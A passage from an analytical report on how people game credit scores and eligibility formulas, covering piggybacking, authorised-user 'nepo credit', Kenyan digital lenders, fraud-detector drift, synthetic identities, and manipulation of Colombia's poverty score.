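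Hu, Huang and Simonov don't firmly choose between the two explanations, but they think timing is unlikely to explain everything, because for most of the period people had no easy way to watch their scores. Until a 2003 law gave Americans a free credit report each year, most saw their report only if they applied for a loan, and no bank offered its cardholders regular score monitoring until 2007.

A third possibility involves no strategy. Suppose a couple apply for a mortgage every few months, and lenders refuse them until a random rise takes their score past 620. They will buy a home soon after the rise, and their score will probably then drop. This can happen even if they don't know their score or the cutoff, because the lenders' rule determines when they can borrow.

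Records of specific actions are more informative than the score alone. Hu, Huang and Simonov classified two ways of raising a score as prudent and two as cosmetic, and compared how often people used them before a purchase.

| Action before buying | Slowest house-price growth | Fastest house-price growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid off a loan without taking a new one (prudent) | 13.0% | 6.8% |
| Paid off a loan and also took a new one (cosmetic) | 3.9% | 7.0% |
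| Had fewer cards near their limit, without a higher limit (prudent) | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Had fewer cards near their limit by other means, such as a higher limit (cosmetic) | 17.7% | 24.0% |

Buyers in fast-growing markets used cosmetic methods more and prudent ones less, as the researchers expected. But some of these labels are doubtful. *Building Credit Histories* (2025) found that lenders typically raise a borrower's credit limit after she opens a card with another company, apparently because they take that company's approval as a good sign. A higher limit may therefore reflect a lender's opinion of the borrower rather than her attempt to raise her score.

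*Credit Score Doctors* describes the experience of one of its authors, who moved to the United States with hardly any credit history. A real estate agent suggested borrowing against an old car, and three one-month loans of $5,000 raised the author's score by more than 140 points, to 745. A scientist at Fair Isaac, which produces the FICO score, also said that a score can improve within a month. Scores can therefore rise very quickly, but these examples don't show how quickly most borrowers learn how to raise them.

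We know the car loans were meant to raise the score because the borrower explained why they took them. A credit file would show only three small loans repaid on time, which could equally have covered emergencies. It also wouldn't show whether the borrower's original score was unfairly low. Bureau records can show that a score rose before a purchase, how it rose, and whether the person later missed payments. To establish intent, researchers also need to find out what people knew about the scoring rule, through interviews, messages, or an experiment that reveals the rule to some people and hides it from others.

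### Lenders' incentives and failed default models

Real estate agents and mortgage companies also wanted borrowers to have higher scores, because they earned money when a sale went through. Hu, Huang and Simonov cite anecdotal evidence that these agents and companies were the main source of help with boosting scores. Manipulation can also take place inside the lender. Hu, Huang and Simonov describe research by Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl, who found that loan officers made repeated attempts to get applications past a cutoff.

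Lenders can also make a score less accurate without anyone changing it. Suppose a model predicts that 10% of borrowers with a score of 620 will default. Its data come from a time when lenders kept their loans and checked each applicant's job as well as her score. Half of the applicants with that score had steady jobs and a 10% risk of default. Lenders refused the other half, who had a 30% risk. If lenders can now sell their loans to investors who look only at the score, they have less reason to check jobs. If they stop checking and accept both halves, the default rate rises to 20%, twice the rate the model predicts, even though no applicant's score or behaviour has changed.

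As Hu, Huang and Simonov summarise it, *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2015), by Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig, shows that default models fitted before the American housing boom gave inaccurate forecasts during the boom, when the variables and incentives were different. This is the Lucas critique applied to lenders. Such changes also make gaming harder to measure, because a rise in defaults among people with a given score could come from borrowers who inflated their scores, lenders who stopped checking, or both.

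### What honest borrowers pay

If crossers pay the same interest rate as other buyers in their band, that rate has to cover the crossers' extra defaults. Hu, Huang and Simonov estimate that this costs the legitimately qualified borrowers as much as 0.24 to 0.38 percentage points a year. Unlike the social burden, this cost falls on people who did nothing to change their scores.

The paper presents this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, without workings, and it looks too high. About 29% of the buyers were crossers. They were 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points more likely than others with the same score to fall behind on the mortgage itself within two years. Even if lenders lost the whole loan every time, spreading the extra losses over all buyers would add only about 7 to 14 basis points a year. Losses might be higher in later years or in particular bands, but lenders recover much of what they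 are owed by selling the home.

The researchers calculate that the higher rate would add $7,100 to $11,200 to the cost of a $100,000 mortgage over its life. That is roughly the added cost for someone who owed the full $100,000 for 30 years. On an ordinary 30-year mortgage at 6%, where the debt shrinks with each payment, it would be about $5,600 to $8,900.

Guttman-Kenney (2026) describes a study of what would happen if credit bureaus temporarily hid all payments missed during a natural disaster. The policy would reduce the accuracy of predictions by only 0.1% to 0.5%. People whose missed payments were hidden would get lower interest rates, and other borrowers would pay for this through higher rates. The study shows how a small loss of information can move costs from one group of borrowers to another, although nobody in this example is gaming the score.

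### Renting a stranger's credit history

It is unclear whether the crossers in *Credit Score Doctors* gamed their scores. The intent is much clearer in piggybacking, where someone pays to be added to a stranger's credit card account. The buyer becomes an authorised user, who may use the card but isn't liable for the debt. The account's whole history then appears in her credit file, including the years before she joined. Unlike a false identity-theft claim, which removes true information from a file, piggybacking adds true information about somebody else.

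Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) explain in *Credit Where None is Due?* why these accounts counted towards scores. In the 1970s, many married women couldn't get credit because lenders had reported the couple's joint accounts only in the husband's name. The Federal Reserve responded with Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. It requires lenders to report accounts on which a customer's spouse is an authorised user, and to consider that history when the spouse applies for credit. But lenders generally reported all authorised users without marking which were spouses, so a scoring company that wanted to count spouses had to count every other authorised user too, including children and strangers.

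Companies that arranged piggybacking for a fee began to appear around 2007. Avery and colleagues cite prices of $1,000 to $2,000 per account, and the cardholder could earn about $200 a month from this. Buyers received neither a card nor the account number, so they couldn't spend the cardholder's money.

Avery and colleagues built a scoring model at the Federal Reserve to find out how much a buyer could gain, and applied it to 232,467 credit records from 2003. They added an imaginary account to each record. The account had been opened in 1987 and had a $15,000 limit, hardly any debt and no late payments. The model's scores ran from 0 to 100, and one point equals about five FICO points.

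| Group | Average gain, in FICO points | Subprime borrowers lifted into a higher band |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 35 | 28% |
| Two or fewer accounts of their own | 97 | 50% |
| Oldest account of their own under two years old | 112 | 43% |
| Two or more delinquencies in the past two years | 29 | 8% |
| White | 28 | 28% |
| Black | 37 | 23% |

Piggybacking helped people with little credit history far more than people with a bad one. A long, clean account can fill a nearly empty file, but recent missed payments still show. Some of the people whose scores rose most may therefore have been good borrowers whom lenders knew too little about. The account used in the study was better than most, so typical gains would be smaller. The study didn't try to count how many people were buying access to accounts.

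About 40% of white people had at least one real authorised-user account, compared with 20% of Black people, and 54% of married women had one, compared with 43% of married men. Black authorised users' accounts also tended to have more of their credit limit in use. On average, authorised-user accounts raised white people's scores by about two FICO points and lowered Black people's by about one. An account bought from a stranger would have raised Black borrowers' scores more than white borrowers' on average. But it would have moved fewer Black than white subprime borrowers into a higher band, presumably because more of the Black borrowers started well below it.

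Removing authorised-user accounts from the model hardly affected its overall accuracy, measured as the largest gap, at any cutoff, between the share of bad borrowers and the share of good borrowers who score below that cutoff. The gap fell from 57.1 to 57.0 percentage points overall, but from 42.7 to 40.2 for people with two or fewer accounts of their own. Authorised-user accounts were therefore useful for judging the people with the most to gain from renting one, at least in 2003, before the trade took off.

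After major lenders complained, Fair Isaac first planned to ignore authorised-user accounts in the next version of its score, FICO 08, according to a 2007 report in American Banker. The company said that about 75% of the 165 million Americans with credit reports would be unaffected, which left more than 40 million who might be affected. John Ulzheimer, a former Fair Isaac manager, expected 2 to 2.5 million people to lose their scores completely. Those at risk included young people who had relied on their parents' cards and divorced women who had relied on their husbands'.

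The company later backed down and, by the time Avery and colleagues wrote in 2010, had revised the score to give these accounts reduced weight instead of none. Excluding them would have fitted badly with the purpose of Regulation B, although VantageScore, a competing score, already did so. Giving the accounts less weight reduces both the reward for piggybacking and the help that spouses and children get.

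### When the account belongs to a parent

Parents often add their children to a credit card as authorised users so that the children can learn to use credit and build a history. Researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison examined 16 years of credit records and found that about 16% of 21-year-olds were authorised users, nearly twice the share in 2010 (Money, 2026). Being on a family member's card raised young people's scores by about 30 points, an advantage the researchers call "nepo credit". The increase ranged from 22 to 42 points, depending on how long they had been on the card.

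With their higher scores, authorised users were 2.7 percentage points more likely to get a car loan and 2.9 points more likely to get a mortgage. The researchers estimated that a score 30 points higher would save about $13,265 in interest on a 30-year mortgage of $350,000.

Authorised users were riskier than their scores implied. They were 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt than people who had started with the same score without this help. For those who gained the longest credit histories this way, the difference was 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points. Their scores also tended to fall over the following years, but many had already taken out loans by then.

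The boost was partly misleading, but probably not entirely. Among the first-time buyers in *Credit Score Doctors*, those in the near-prime band were about 11 percentage points more likely to be delinquent within two years than those in the prime band, whose scores were 60 points higher. If a 30-point boost contained no information, authorised users should have been roughly 5 percentage points more likely to be delinquent than others with the same score. The actual difference was much smaller. This comparison is very rough because it mixes different people, years and scores, but it suggests that a parent's credit history contains some information about the child.

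Ghent and Kudlyak (2016), in *Intergenerational Linkages in Household Credit*, found that parents' credit characteristics correlate with their children's later scores and defaults. Parents may teach their children to manage money or help with a payment in a bad month. If a young person is added to a parent's card account and learns to pay on time by using the card, her higher score partly reflects improvement. If she never uses the card and her habits don't change, the higher score is closer to gaming, even if the parent meant only to help. The credit file looks the same in both cases, and much the same when someone pays to be added to a stranger's account.

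Family help gives some people a head start that others can't get, whether or not it counts as gaming. *Born to be Subprime* found that inherited credit histories raise people's first scores, which are very persistent and have lasting effects on access to credit. But borrowed histories are unlikely to explain most of the differences between groups. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) used data covering the whole US population and found large gaps in scores by race and class. These gaps emerge by age 25, mainly because of differences in missed payments.

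### Scores that look further back

Hu, Huang and Simonov recommend that lenders consider how a borrower reached her current score, for example by requiring it to have been above 620 for a considerable time. This would help whether borrowers who had recently crossed 620 had boosted their scores, timed their applications or been lucky, so the lender wouldn't need to know their intent. People could still game the rule, but they would have to start earlier and keep their scores up for longer.

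Car insurance illustrates the problem with a short observation period. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) cites research showing that drivers changed how they drove while insurers temporarily monitored them to set premiums, which made the insurers' predictions worse.

Piggybacking defeats some versions of such a rule. Joining an account opened in 1987 immediately adds decades of history to a person's file, so a score that rewards old accounts makes piggybacking more valuable. A lender that instead checked the score the applicant actually had a year ago would see the figure from before she joined the account.

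Newer scores already use trended data, such as whether a person's card balances have been rising or falling over the past two years. *BNPL, Rent and Trended Data are Reshaping How Borrowers are Judged* (Raynaud, 2026) describes such data as reshaping mortgage decisions. *How could new credit score rules affect homebuyers?* (Levinson) reports that, as of November 2026, approved lenders could use one of these scores, VantageScore 4.0, for eligible Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, but not yet another, FICO 10T. Trended data should make a sudden drop in balances just before an application less useful, but whether people game these scores less in practice is still unknown.

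Rewarding long credit histories also puts newcomers at a disadvantage. *Credit Scores* (2024) found that the length of a person's credit history accounts for 15% of the variation in conventional scores, but only 8% in a machine-learning model built to predict default. This suggests that conventional scores already give it too much weight, which hurts young borrowers in particular. Immigrants face a similar problem. Guttman-Kenney summarises research with Tony Cookson and Will Mullins which found that immigrants to the United States score 27 points higher on average at age 30 than others of the same age in the same area, but by 37 are still less likely to have ever had a mortgage or car loan.

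The mortgage market has also become stricter since the period that *Credit Score Doctors* covers. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) found that lenders made about 1.08 million home-purchase loans to people with scores of 601 to 660 in 2000, but only 293,000 in 2025. If lenders also required a year of good scores, they would delay honest borrowers in this range who had recently recovered from a setback, as well as those who had inflated their scores.

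## Digital lenders and fraud teams: insider reports and production data

Credit bureau files can show that a score rose before a loan, but seldom why. People who build scores for digital lenders know more about why scores rise, because they chose which behaviour the score rewards and hear how customers react. Fraud teams know less about their adversaries, but they handle enough transactions to measure how much worse a detector gets over time.

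From February to November 2025, Mwesigwa and colleagues studied the people who build credit scores in Nairobi. They observed four startups and held 32 interviews with 30 people, most of whom worked in data science or finance. The study gives a close view of lenders' defences but is weaker on borrowers, because most of its evidence about gaming is what lenders thought their customers were doing.

### Saving to raise a loan limit

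M-Shwari gave customers a reason to change how they used their accounts. According to GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, a customer's later loan limits depended on how regularly she saved with the service and whether she had repaid earlier loans. In the service's early years, loans ranged from 100 to 20,000 shillings, lasted 30 days and carried a 7.5% fee.

In NextBillion's *International lenders battle to keep up with Kenyan rivals*, a journalist recalls a Friday night about a year after the launch, when a group of students signed up, made small deposits and had 6,000 shillings between them within minutes. The deposits may only have activated their accounts, so this could be an example of easy credit rather than gaming. More systematic evidence comes from a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, cited in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, in which qualifying for a larger loan was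 among the five most common reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts.

This is gaming if the customer withdraws the money as soon as her limit rises, but it may be improvement if she keeps it for a bad month. The survey recorded people's motives but not what they did with the money afterwards.

The Kenyan bank whose limits were open to manipulation also capped how much account activity could raise them. Its data scientist told Mwesigwa and colleagues that limits could now rise only by a certain percentage "even if you game as many times as possible". Bureau data make up 85% of the final score and the internal part makes up the other 15%. If both parts run from 0 to 100, a customer who raises the internal part by 40 points gains only 6 points overall.

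This defence disadvantages the many people with thin or damaged bureau files. A draft report for the World Bank and its private-sector arm found that bureau data covered only 40% of Kenya's micro, small and medium-sized businesses. Owners of the other 60% would be scored mostly on a nearly empty file. By 2020, lenders had reported more than 2.6 million Kenyans to the bureaus for unpaid debts, and about 15% of them owed less than two dollars.

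Getting off the list required a clearance certificate. FSD Kenya's *Digital Credit in Kenya* (2025), which analyses a 2017 survey, puts the certificate's cost at well over 2,000 shillings, or about $20. Someone who owed $2 would have had to pay ten times that amount for the certificate.

Bureau data are harder to inflate than account activity, but they can be out of date. FSD Kenya found that lenders reported to the bureaus only once a month, so a customer could borrow from dozens of them on the same day without any of them knowing about the other loans. The Moonshot developer said people with large cash flows often had loans from five or six lenders and chose whom to repay first. A score that relies mainly on bureau data would miss the newest of these loans.

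Monthly retraining can also leave a lender two months behind a new trick. Suppose a lender makes 30-day loans, counts a borrower as in default 15 days after the due date, and retrains its model on the first of each month. If borrowers learn a trick on 1 June, the first affected loans get their labels in mid-July, and the lender doesn't retrain on them until 1 August. Even then, most of the training data come from before the trick spread. By contrast, people in the Kenyan experiment changed their phone use within a week of seeing a rule.

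### Building a record in order to default

Even a record of past repayment can mislead a lender, because some people repay small loans only to qualify for a larger one that they won't repay.

WeeTracker's *FINTECH FRAUD* reports a Kenyan police investigation into a group of suspects aged 30 or younger. They allegedly used many SIM cards, borrowing and repaying on each until it reached its loan limit, then taking a final loan and throwing the card away. These are preliminary police allegations, but the tactic fits the worry of lenders in Nairobi that borrowers would work their way up to higher limits.

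The clearest case of someone studying a rule comes from a 2015 Bloomberg story cited by Björkegren and colleagues, *Phone Stats Unlock a Million Loans a Month for Africa Lender*. A fraudster used 30 SIM cards over several months to work out the lender's approval patterns, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. This is only one case, and it probably reached the press because the theft was so large and sudden. A customer who used the same patterns to borrow slightly more would have gone unnoticed.

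Suppose a lender sets a new customer's limit at 500 shillings and doubles it after each repayment until it reaches 16,000, charging M-Shwari's fee of 7.5% on each loan. An honest customer who repays all six loans pays 2,363 shillings in fees. Someone who repays the first five and disappears with the sixth has paid 1,163, so the lender loses 14,837, which is more than the fees from six honest customers. Raising the limit gradually delays the fraud by about five months but doesn't make it unprofitable. Smaller steps would help, but honest customers would wait longer for a useful loan.

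Repayment can become a less reliable signal even without fraud. *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (2022), a study of instant-loan apps in India, found that some apps presented higher credit limits like levels in a video game. They first offered 5,000 to 10,000 rupees, and users unlocked larger amounts as they neared the end of their repayments. One borrower described clearing levels as addictive, and people kept up partly by borrowing from one app to repay another. Each repayment makes such a borrower look more reliable on the app that receives it, although her total debt may be growing.

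### When ordinary conduct looks suspicious

Moonshot gives each phone an identifier and checks whether other people have used it to borrow, which can flag families who share a phone as well as fraudsters. Mwesigwa and colleagues note that phone sharing is common among rural people and poorer people in cities, the customers that digital lenders say they want to include.

Even a useful warning sign can produce mostly false alarms if fraud is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants are fraudsters, and 80 of them use a phone that someone else has used to apply. If one in ten honest applicants also shares a phone, a rule that flags shared phones will flag 80 fraudsters and 990 honest people, so about 93% of its alarms will be false.

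Some borrowers look for ways around a score they think is unfair. A woman in the Indian study borrowed through her husband's phone because she guessed that loan limits reflected men's higher pay and different phone use. Another participant, who identified as dark-skinned, talked about digitally lightening their face in case the system was less accurate for people with dark skin. Both responses are gaming on the plain definition, though Cofone and Strandburg might call them error correction. The woman's response could also trigger a shared-phone rule, which might be unfair to her in a different way.

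Lenders also treat recent changes to a phone number as a warning sign. GSMA's *Leading lender steps up detection of fraudulent digital loans* (2025) describes a European lender targeted by fraudsters who posed as loan brokers, obtained people's personal details and sometimes took over their SIM cards to intercept passwords. The lender automatically blocks about 0.5% of applications because they follow a recent change of this kind. This protects people whose numbers have been stolen, but it can also block someone who has just replaced a lost phone. The 0.5% therefore measures how often the rule is triggered, not how much fraud it stops. GSMA promotes the service that performs these checks.

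### Why high default rates don't prove gaming

Practitioners in Nairobi judge their models by the Gini coefficient, which equals 2 × AUC − 1. A bank data scientist told Mwesigwa and colleagues that a decent model for new applicants has a Gini of at least 0.3 (an AUC of 0.65) and a good model for existing customers has 0.6 (an AUC of 0.8). The gap shows how much lenders rely on past dealings with a customer.

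A product lead at another bank complained that scorecards with Ginis of 0.80 to 0.85 were followed by default rates of 15% to 30%. Mwesigwa and colleagues calculate that such Ginis should produce default rates of only 3% to 6%, and that the real Gini was probably 0.25 at most. But neither figure can be worked out from the other alone, because the Gini measures how well a model ranks borrowers, while the default rate also depends on how risky the applicants are and how many of them the bank approves. A bank that approved everyone would get the default rate of the whole population, however well it ranked them. The scorecards may have deteriorated after launch, but these figures aren't enough to establish that.

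Kenya's Hustler Fund, a government digital loan scheme launched in November 2022, also had high default rates for reasons other than gaming. A civil rights group put the rate as high as 68.3%, compared with roughly 40% for mobile loans generally. According to an engineering manager at a phone company, the scheme did not use sports betting or account turnover as signals, because existing scores excluded most of the population. The president also announced that the Fund would not report defaulters to the credit bureaus.

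Losing the betting signal probably explains little of this gap. In FSD Kenya's analysis, people who bet on their phones made up a fifth of digital borrowers and had a 62% chance of having paid late or defaulted, compared with 50% for borrowers overall. Turning them all away would have lowered the overall figure only to 47%. The decision not to report defaulters seems more important, because it gave people less reason to repay. The same borrowers, with the same signals, could have defaulted more often on loans from the Fund than on loans from an ordinary lender.

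### Why fraud teams notice adaptation late

A lender knows when a loan is due, but a payment company may learn that a transaction was fraudulent only when the cardholder reads a statement and complains, perhaps weeks later. If the company blocks a payment, it may never find out whether the customer was honest. But attackers learn at once whether a payment went through, and can probe the system to see what it refuses. In the terms of Zrnic and colleagues, the fraud team usually leads because its opponents can adapt between its updates.

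The company's losses can therefore look stable even when it is catching a smaller share of fraud. Suppose attackers make 200 attempts in one month and the company blocks 180. The next month they have a better idea of what works, so they make only 100 attempts, and the company blocks 80. Twenty frauds succeed each month, so losses look stable, but the share that gets through has doubled from 10% to 20%. The company could notice this if it knew how many of its blocked payments were fraudulent. One way to find out is to let a small random sample of them through, but the company loses money whenever one turns out to be fraudulent.

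Even when errors rise, the team has to decide whether the rise is more than chance. *When to Retrain* (2026) opens with a fraud model whose error rate climbs by 5% in an afternoon. If the model normally makes 400 errors in an afternoon and they occur independently, chance alone will raise that number by at least 5% on about one afternoon in six. The team would waste a lot of effort if it retrained every time, but waiting for certainty would leave a real weakness open.

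Retraining also takes time, and the old model keeps making decisions until the new one is running. *When to Retrain* notes that companies commonly retrain on a fixed schedule, partly because they have little evidence about when another policy would do better. Research on drift has focused much more on detecting a change than on whether responding to it is worthwhile.

### How fast fraud detection decays

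*Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) describes what happens to a static model, which a company trains once and leaves alone. The model performed much worse than expected on later data. The paper attributes this to real concept drift, which it defines as

pₜ₊₁(Y | X) ≠ pₜ(Y | X).

Here X is a transaction's features and Y is whether it is fraudulent, so real drift means that transactions with the same features have become more or less likely to be fraud. In virtual drift, the mix of transactions changes but that likelihood doesn't, as could happen when more people buy gifts in December. Fraudsters who imitate ordinary purchases cause real drift. A new scam by people who know nothing about the detector also causes it, so the definition doesn't distinguish adaptation from other causes.

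*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) gives more recent measurements. It tested the Isolation Forest, a method that looks for unusual records and doesn't need fraud labels, on four successive periods of data. The paper reports F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of fraud caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

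| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| F1 of the static model, first to last period | 0.27 to 0.20 |
| Fall in F1 across all models | 24–30% |
| Fall in the area under the precision-recall curve, all models | 45–49% |
| Advantage of retrained models over the static one, F1 | 6.4–9.5% |
| Advantage of retrained models over the static one, area under the curve | 1.2–8.8% |

Retraining helped in every period but recovered only a small part of the loss. In the last period, an advantage of 6.4% to 9.5% would raise F1 from 0.20 to about 0.21 or 0.22, recovering roughly a fifth to a quarter of the 0.07 the static model had lost.

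Part of the decline may have happened because fraud became rarer. The largest drop came between the second and third periods, when the fraud rate fell from 3.49% to 3.13%. When fraud is rarer, a larger share of alarms is false even if the detector works as before. The table below shows this for a made-up detector that catches half of all fraud.

| For every 10,000 transactions | Frauds caught | Honest transactions flagged | F1 |
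| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud rate of 3.49% | 175 | 772 | 0.27 |
| Fraud rate of 3.13%, same detector | 157 | 775 | 0.25 |
| Fraud rate of 3.13%, worse detector | 157 | 1,096 | 0.20 |

In this example, the lower fraud rate accounts for about a quarter of the fall in F1. The rest comes from the detector flagging more honest people. By the last row, seven out of eight alarms are false, compared with about four out of five at the start. Honest customers are flagged more often when a company keeps catching the same share of fraud with an ageing model. A company might instead keep the number of alarms steady and let more fraud through.

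The paper's other tests also suggest that old training data were only part of the problem. The researchers trained a separate model on each of the four periods and tested it on all four. In two periods, the model trained on that period had a lower F1 than a model trained on a different one, which should not have happened if outdated training data were the main problem. The model trained on the last period had the largest area under the curve in all four, perhaps because that period contained a wider range of fraud.

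The detectors' performance declined over time, but not because fraudsters had adapted to them. The test used past transactions, so the fraudsters had never faced these detectors. The fraudsters may have been adapting to whatever system was in use at the time, but the decline would look similar if customers' shopping habits had changed.

### Telling adaptation from ordinary drift

Adaptation and a general worsening of conditions can produce different patterns in the data, at least when the decision-maker sees everyone's outcome. Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers, half with high deposits and half with low ones. In one scenario, rising prices add five percentage points to everyone's risk of default. In another, 200 typical borrowers from the low group inflate their deposits.

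| | High deposits | Low deposits | Default rate overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 500 people, 5% default | 500 people, 15% default | 10% |
| Prices rise, nobody games | 500 people, 10% default | 500 people, 20% default | 15% |
| Prices steady, 200 people game | 700 people, 7.9% default | 300 people, 15% default | 10% |

The full table makes the two cases easy to tell apart. Higher prices raise the default rate in both groups, while gaming makes the high-deposit group larger and riskier without changing the overall rate. But a lender that approves only people with high deposits sees just the first column, where defaults rise in both cases. Gaming also brings in more qualifying applicants, but so could a successful advertising campaign.

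Comparing signals can help distinguish gaming from other changes. If deposits are easy to inflate and account age is not, gaming should weaken deposits as a signal much more than account age. A stronger test would apply two versions of a rule to randomly chosen groups of customers. Changes in prices or shopping habits would affect both groups, while people who adapted to one version would mainly worsen that version's results. The Kenyan experiment did something close to this. Such a test works less well against organised fraudsters, who can move their attempts to whichever group has the weaker rule.

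### Invented people and disowned debts

Fraudsters can also apply as a borrower who doesn't exist. In synthetic identity fraud, which the World Bank lists among the risks of digital credit, criminals combine details of different people to create a new identity. They can then use it to obtain a loan, renew one or increase its size. Like piggybacking, this can give a lender a misleading history.

Synthetic identities are hard to count because there may be no victim who recognises the debt and complains, so official counts of identity-theft complaints would miss many cases. When the invented borrower stops paying, the lender may record an ordinary default, then retrain its model as if a real borrower had run into trouble.

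Companies that sell fraud detection publish their own estimates of fraud. WardsAuto reports that one vendor put fraudulent activity in American car loans at $7.7 billion for one year. The vendor's analysts identified 16,641 suspicious applications in 2022. In the most extreme case, one applicant sought 104 loans in six months using 100 different Social Security numbers. She asked for $2.9 million in total, or about $28,000 per loan, and some of the applications succeeded.

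If the average suspicious application was for the same amount, all 16,641 would total about $464 million, or 6% of the headline $7.7 billion. The rest presumably comes from extrapolation or from a broader definition of fraud. The headline figure also shouldn't be read as lenders' losses, since many suspicious applications fail and some are probably honest. The individual case is useful evidence that one person can test many lenders quickly, but the total is not a reliable measure of how common this is.

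Some people falsely claim identity theft to get their own debts removed from their credit files. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a credit bureau that receives an identity-theft report and proof of identity generally has four business days to block the disputed information. The bureau can refuse or lift the block if the claim misrepresents the facts. Blocking protects victims from debts they never took on, but when a borrower gets her own debts blocked, her score rises even though she is no more likely to repay.

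The damage goes beyond her own loan. Suppose 10 of 100 similar borrowers default, and three get their defaults removed through false claims. The files then show seven defaults, so a model fitted to them will underestimate the whole group's risk. A lender could respond by distrusting people who report identity theft, but that would further harm the real victims. Kenyan borrowers who inherit someone else's debts with a resold phone number face a similar problem, because a borrower trying to avoid their own debts could give the same explanation.

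### How AI tools change the cost of imitation

A person would have to change her habits for months to alter some signals, such as how regularly she pays her utility bills, but she can change others in a moment, such as which device she uses to visit a lender's website. Generative AI makes it easier to produce signals that used to take effort, including application letters, plausible conversations and supporting documents. An AI agent could also keep up routine account activity that a person would soon find tedious. Generative AI has less effect on signals that depend on other people or on money the applicant doesn't have.

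Frankel and Kartik's model suggests that unequal access to these tools would be especially damaging. In their formula, gaming shifts a signal by mβγ, where m is how easy the signal is to manipulate, β is the weight placed on it, and γ is a person's gaming ability. If AI doubles m and β stays the same, the variance from differences in gaming ability quadruples. If everyone had the same tools, those differences might shrink, and a lender could correct for more of the gaming.

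That correction fails if raising a score becomes too easy. In the threshold example, if a tool cut the cost of each point from 0.5 to 0.05 for everyone, people would be willing to raise their scores by up to 20 points on a 10-point scale. Every applicant could then reach any threshold, which would make the signal useless.

Imitation is a particular threat to detectors like the Isolation Forest, because they assume that fraud looks unusual. Better imitation would produce the decay that *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* measured, but the paper's figures don't link the decline to AI. The main tactics practitioners described in Nairobi in 2025 were also simple, such as padding account activity and changing SIM cards. These sources are much stronger evidence that imitation can weaken detectors than for any estimate of how much it does.

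AI agents can also make honest customers look suspicious. An agent that compares loans or buys things for a customer may work faster and more regularly than she would, and a detector trained on human browsing could treat this as an attack. Retraining would help only if the company had let enough of these customers through to learn that they were honest.

### What insiders have reason to leave out

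When Moonshot launched a new credit score with a data company in 2025, its chief technology officer told the audience that the score was 80% better than three industry-standard scores, which he didn't name, at separating good borrowers from bad. Mwesigwa and colleagues report the claim as part of the show, which included confetti and music. The 80% figure can't be interpreted without knowing the rival scores, the borrowers and the measure used.

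Selective reporting affects the more modest accounts too. Some people in the study were bound by confidentiality agreements, and Moonshot asked the researchers not to reveal a signal that helped it allow for gambling. A bank employee can safely describe a weakness that the bank has fixed, but one that customers are still exploiting is a trade secret, and employees can't mention one that the bank hasn't noticed. Insider reports therefore probably make defences look more successful than they are.

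Sellers of fraud detection, by contrast, have reason to exaggerate the threat, and neither group has much reason to count the honest people it turns away. The European lender's 0.5% would be much more informative if the lender also reported how many blocked applicants later proved their identity, how long that took, and how many gave up.

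## Public programmes, inspections and job applications: how fast people adapted

Researchers can measure how quickly people adapt to a rule only if they know when people learned it or when it became easier to get around. Lenders seldom publish these dates. Some government programmes and one online job market have left clearer records. None of them used a credit score, but they show how long people take to adapt once they can.

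### A poverty formula in Colombia

In the 1990s, Colombia began using a poverty score to decide who could get social benefits. Municipal staff went door to door with a questionnaire about housing, utilities, schooling, income and family size, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the scores of about 18 million urban residents interviewed between 1994 and 2003.

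Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. Until then, the number of people at each score had changed smoothly around the cutoff of 47. In 1998, far more people scored just below the cutoff than just above it. The drop at the cutoff, roughly in percentage points of each year's interviews, was under 0.1 in every year up to 1997, 0.87 in 1998 and 1.68 in 2001. The manipulation therefore began within about 17 months of the formula's release and grew for another three years.

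Camacho and Conover also applied the formula to national household surveys from 1997 and 2003, which did not affect anyone's benefits, and found no cliff. A recession or a quirk of the formula is therefore unlikely to have produced the pattern.

Much of the evidence of cheating points to people inside the system. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All had a score of 31, the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor and data entry clerk. Across the country, the researchers found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, 97% of whom scored below the cutoff. Individual families may also have lied to interviewers, and there were stories of people hiding their possessions or borrowing children.

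The recorded scores mostly matched the recorded answers, so the cheats had usually changed the answers instead of overwriting the total. This made the formula very useful to them, because an official who had it could work out a set of answers that scored below 47 and enter them again and again.

Local politicians had a motive because benefits could win votes. Before the formula came out, many residents thought an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities held unusually many interviews around elections. Those peaks disappeared after 1998. The cliff was larger where the previous mayoral race had been closer, but only in the six months before an election. Residents were learning around this time that they needed a low score as well as an interview, so the release of the formula may not fully explain the change.

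Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. This is what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, much less certain than the count of near-identical records. Some of these people may have belonged to poor families that the formula had wrongly excluded. In that case the false answers corrected an error, though the officials who entered them were still committing fraud.

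The government started a second census in 2003, with new questions and a secret formula. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Martha Bottia, Lina Cardona and Carlos Medina that found individuals manipulated this version too.

### Hidden televisions in Indonesia

Indonesia also uses a census of household possessions to choose who gets benefits, but it has never released the formula. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, tested whether people respond to the questions alone. They persuaded the government to vary the questions in its 2015 census, which covered 25 million households. In randomly chosen provinces, the census asked whether the household owned a flat-screen television, and elsewhere it asked about the number of rooms. A second random draw decided whether it asked about SIM cards or toilets.

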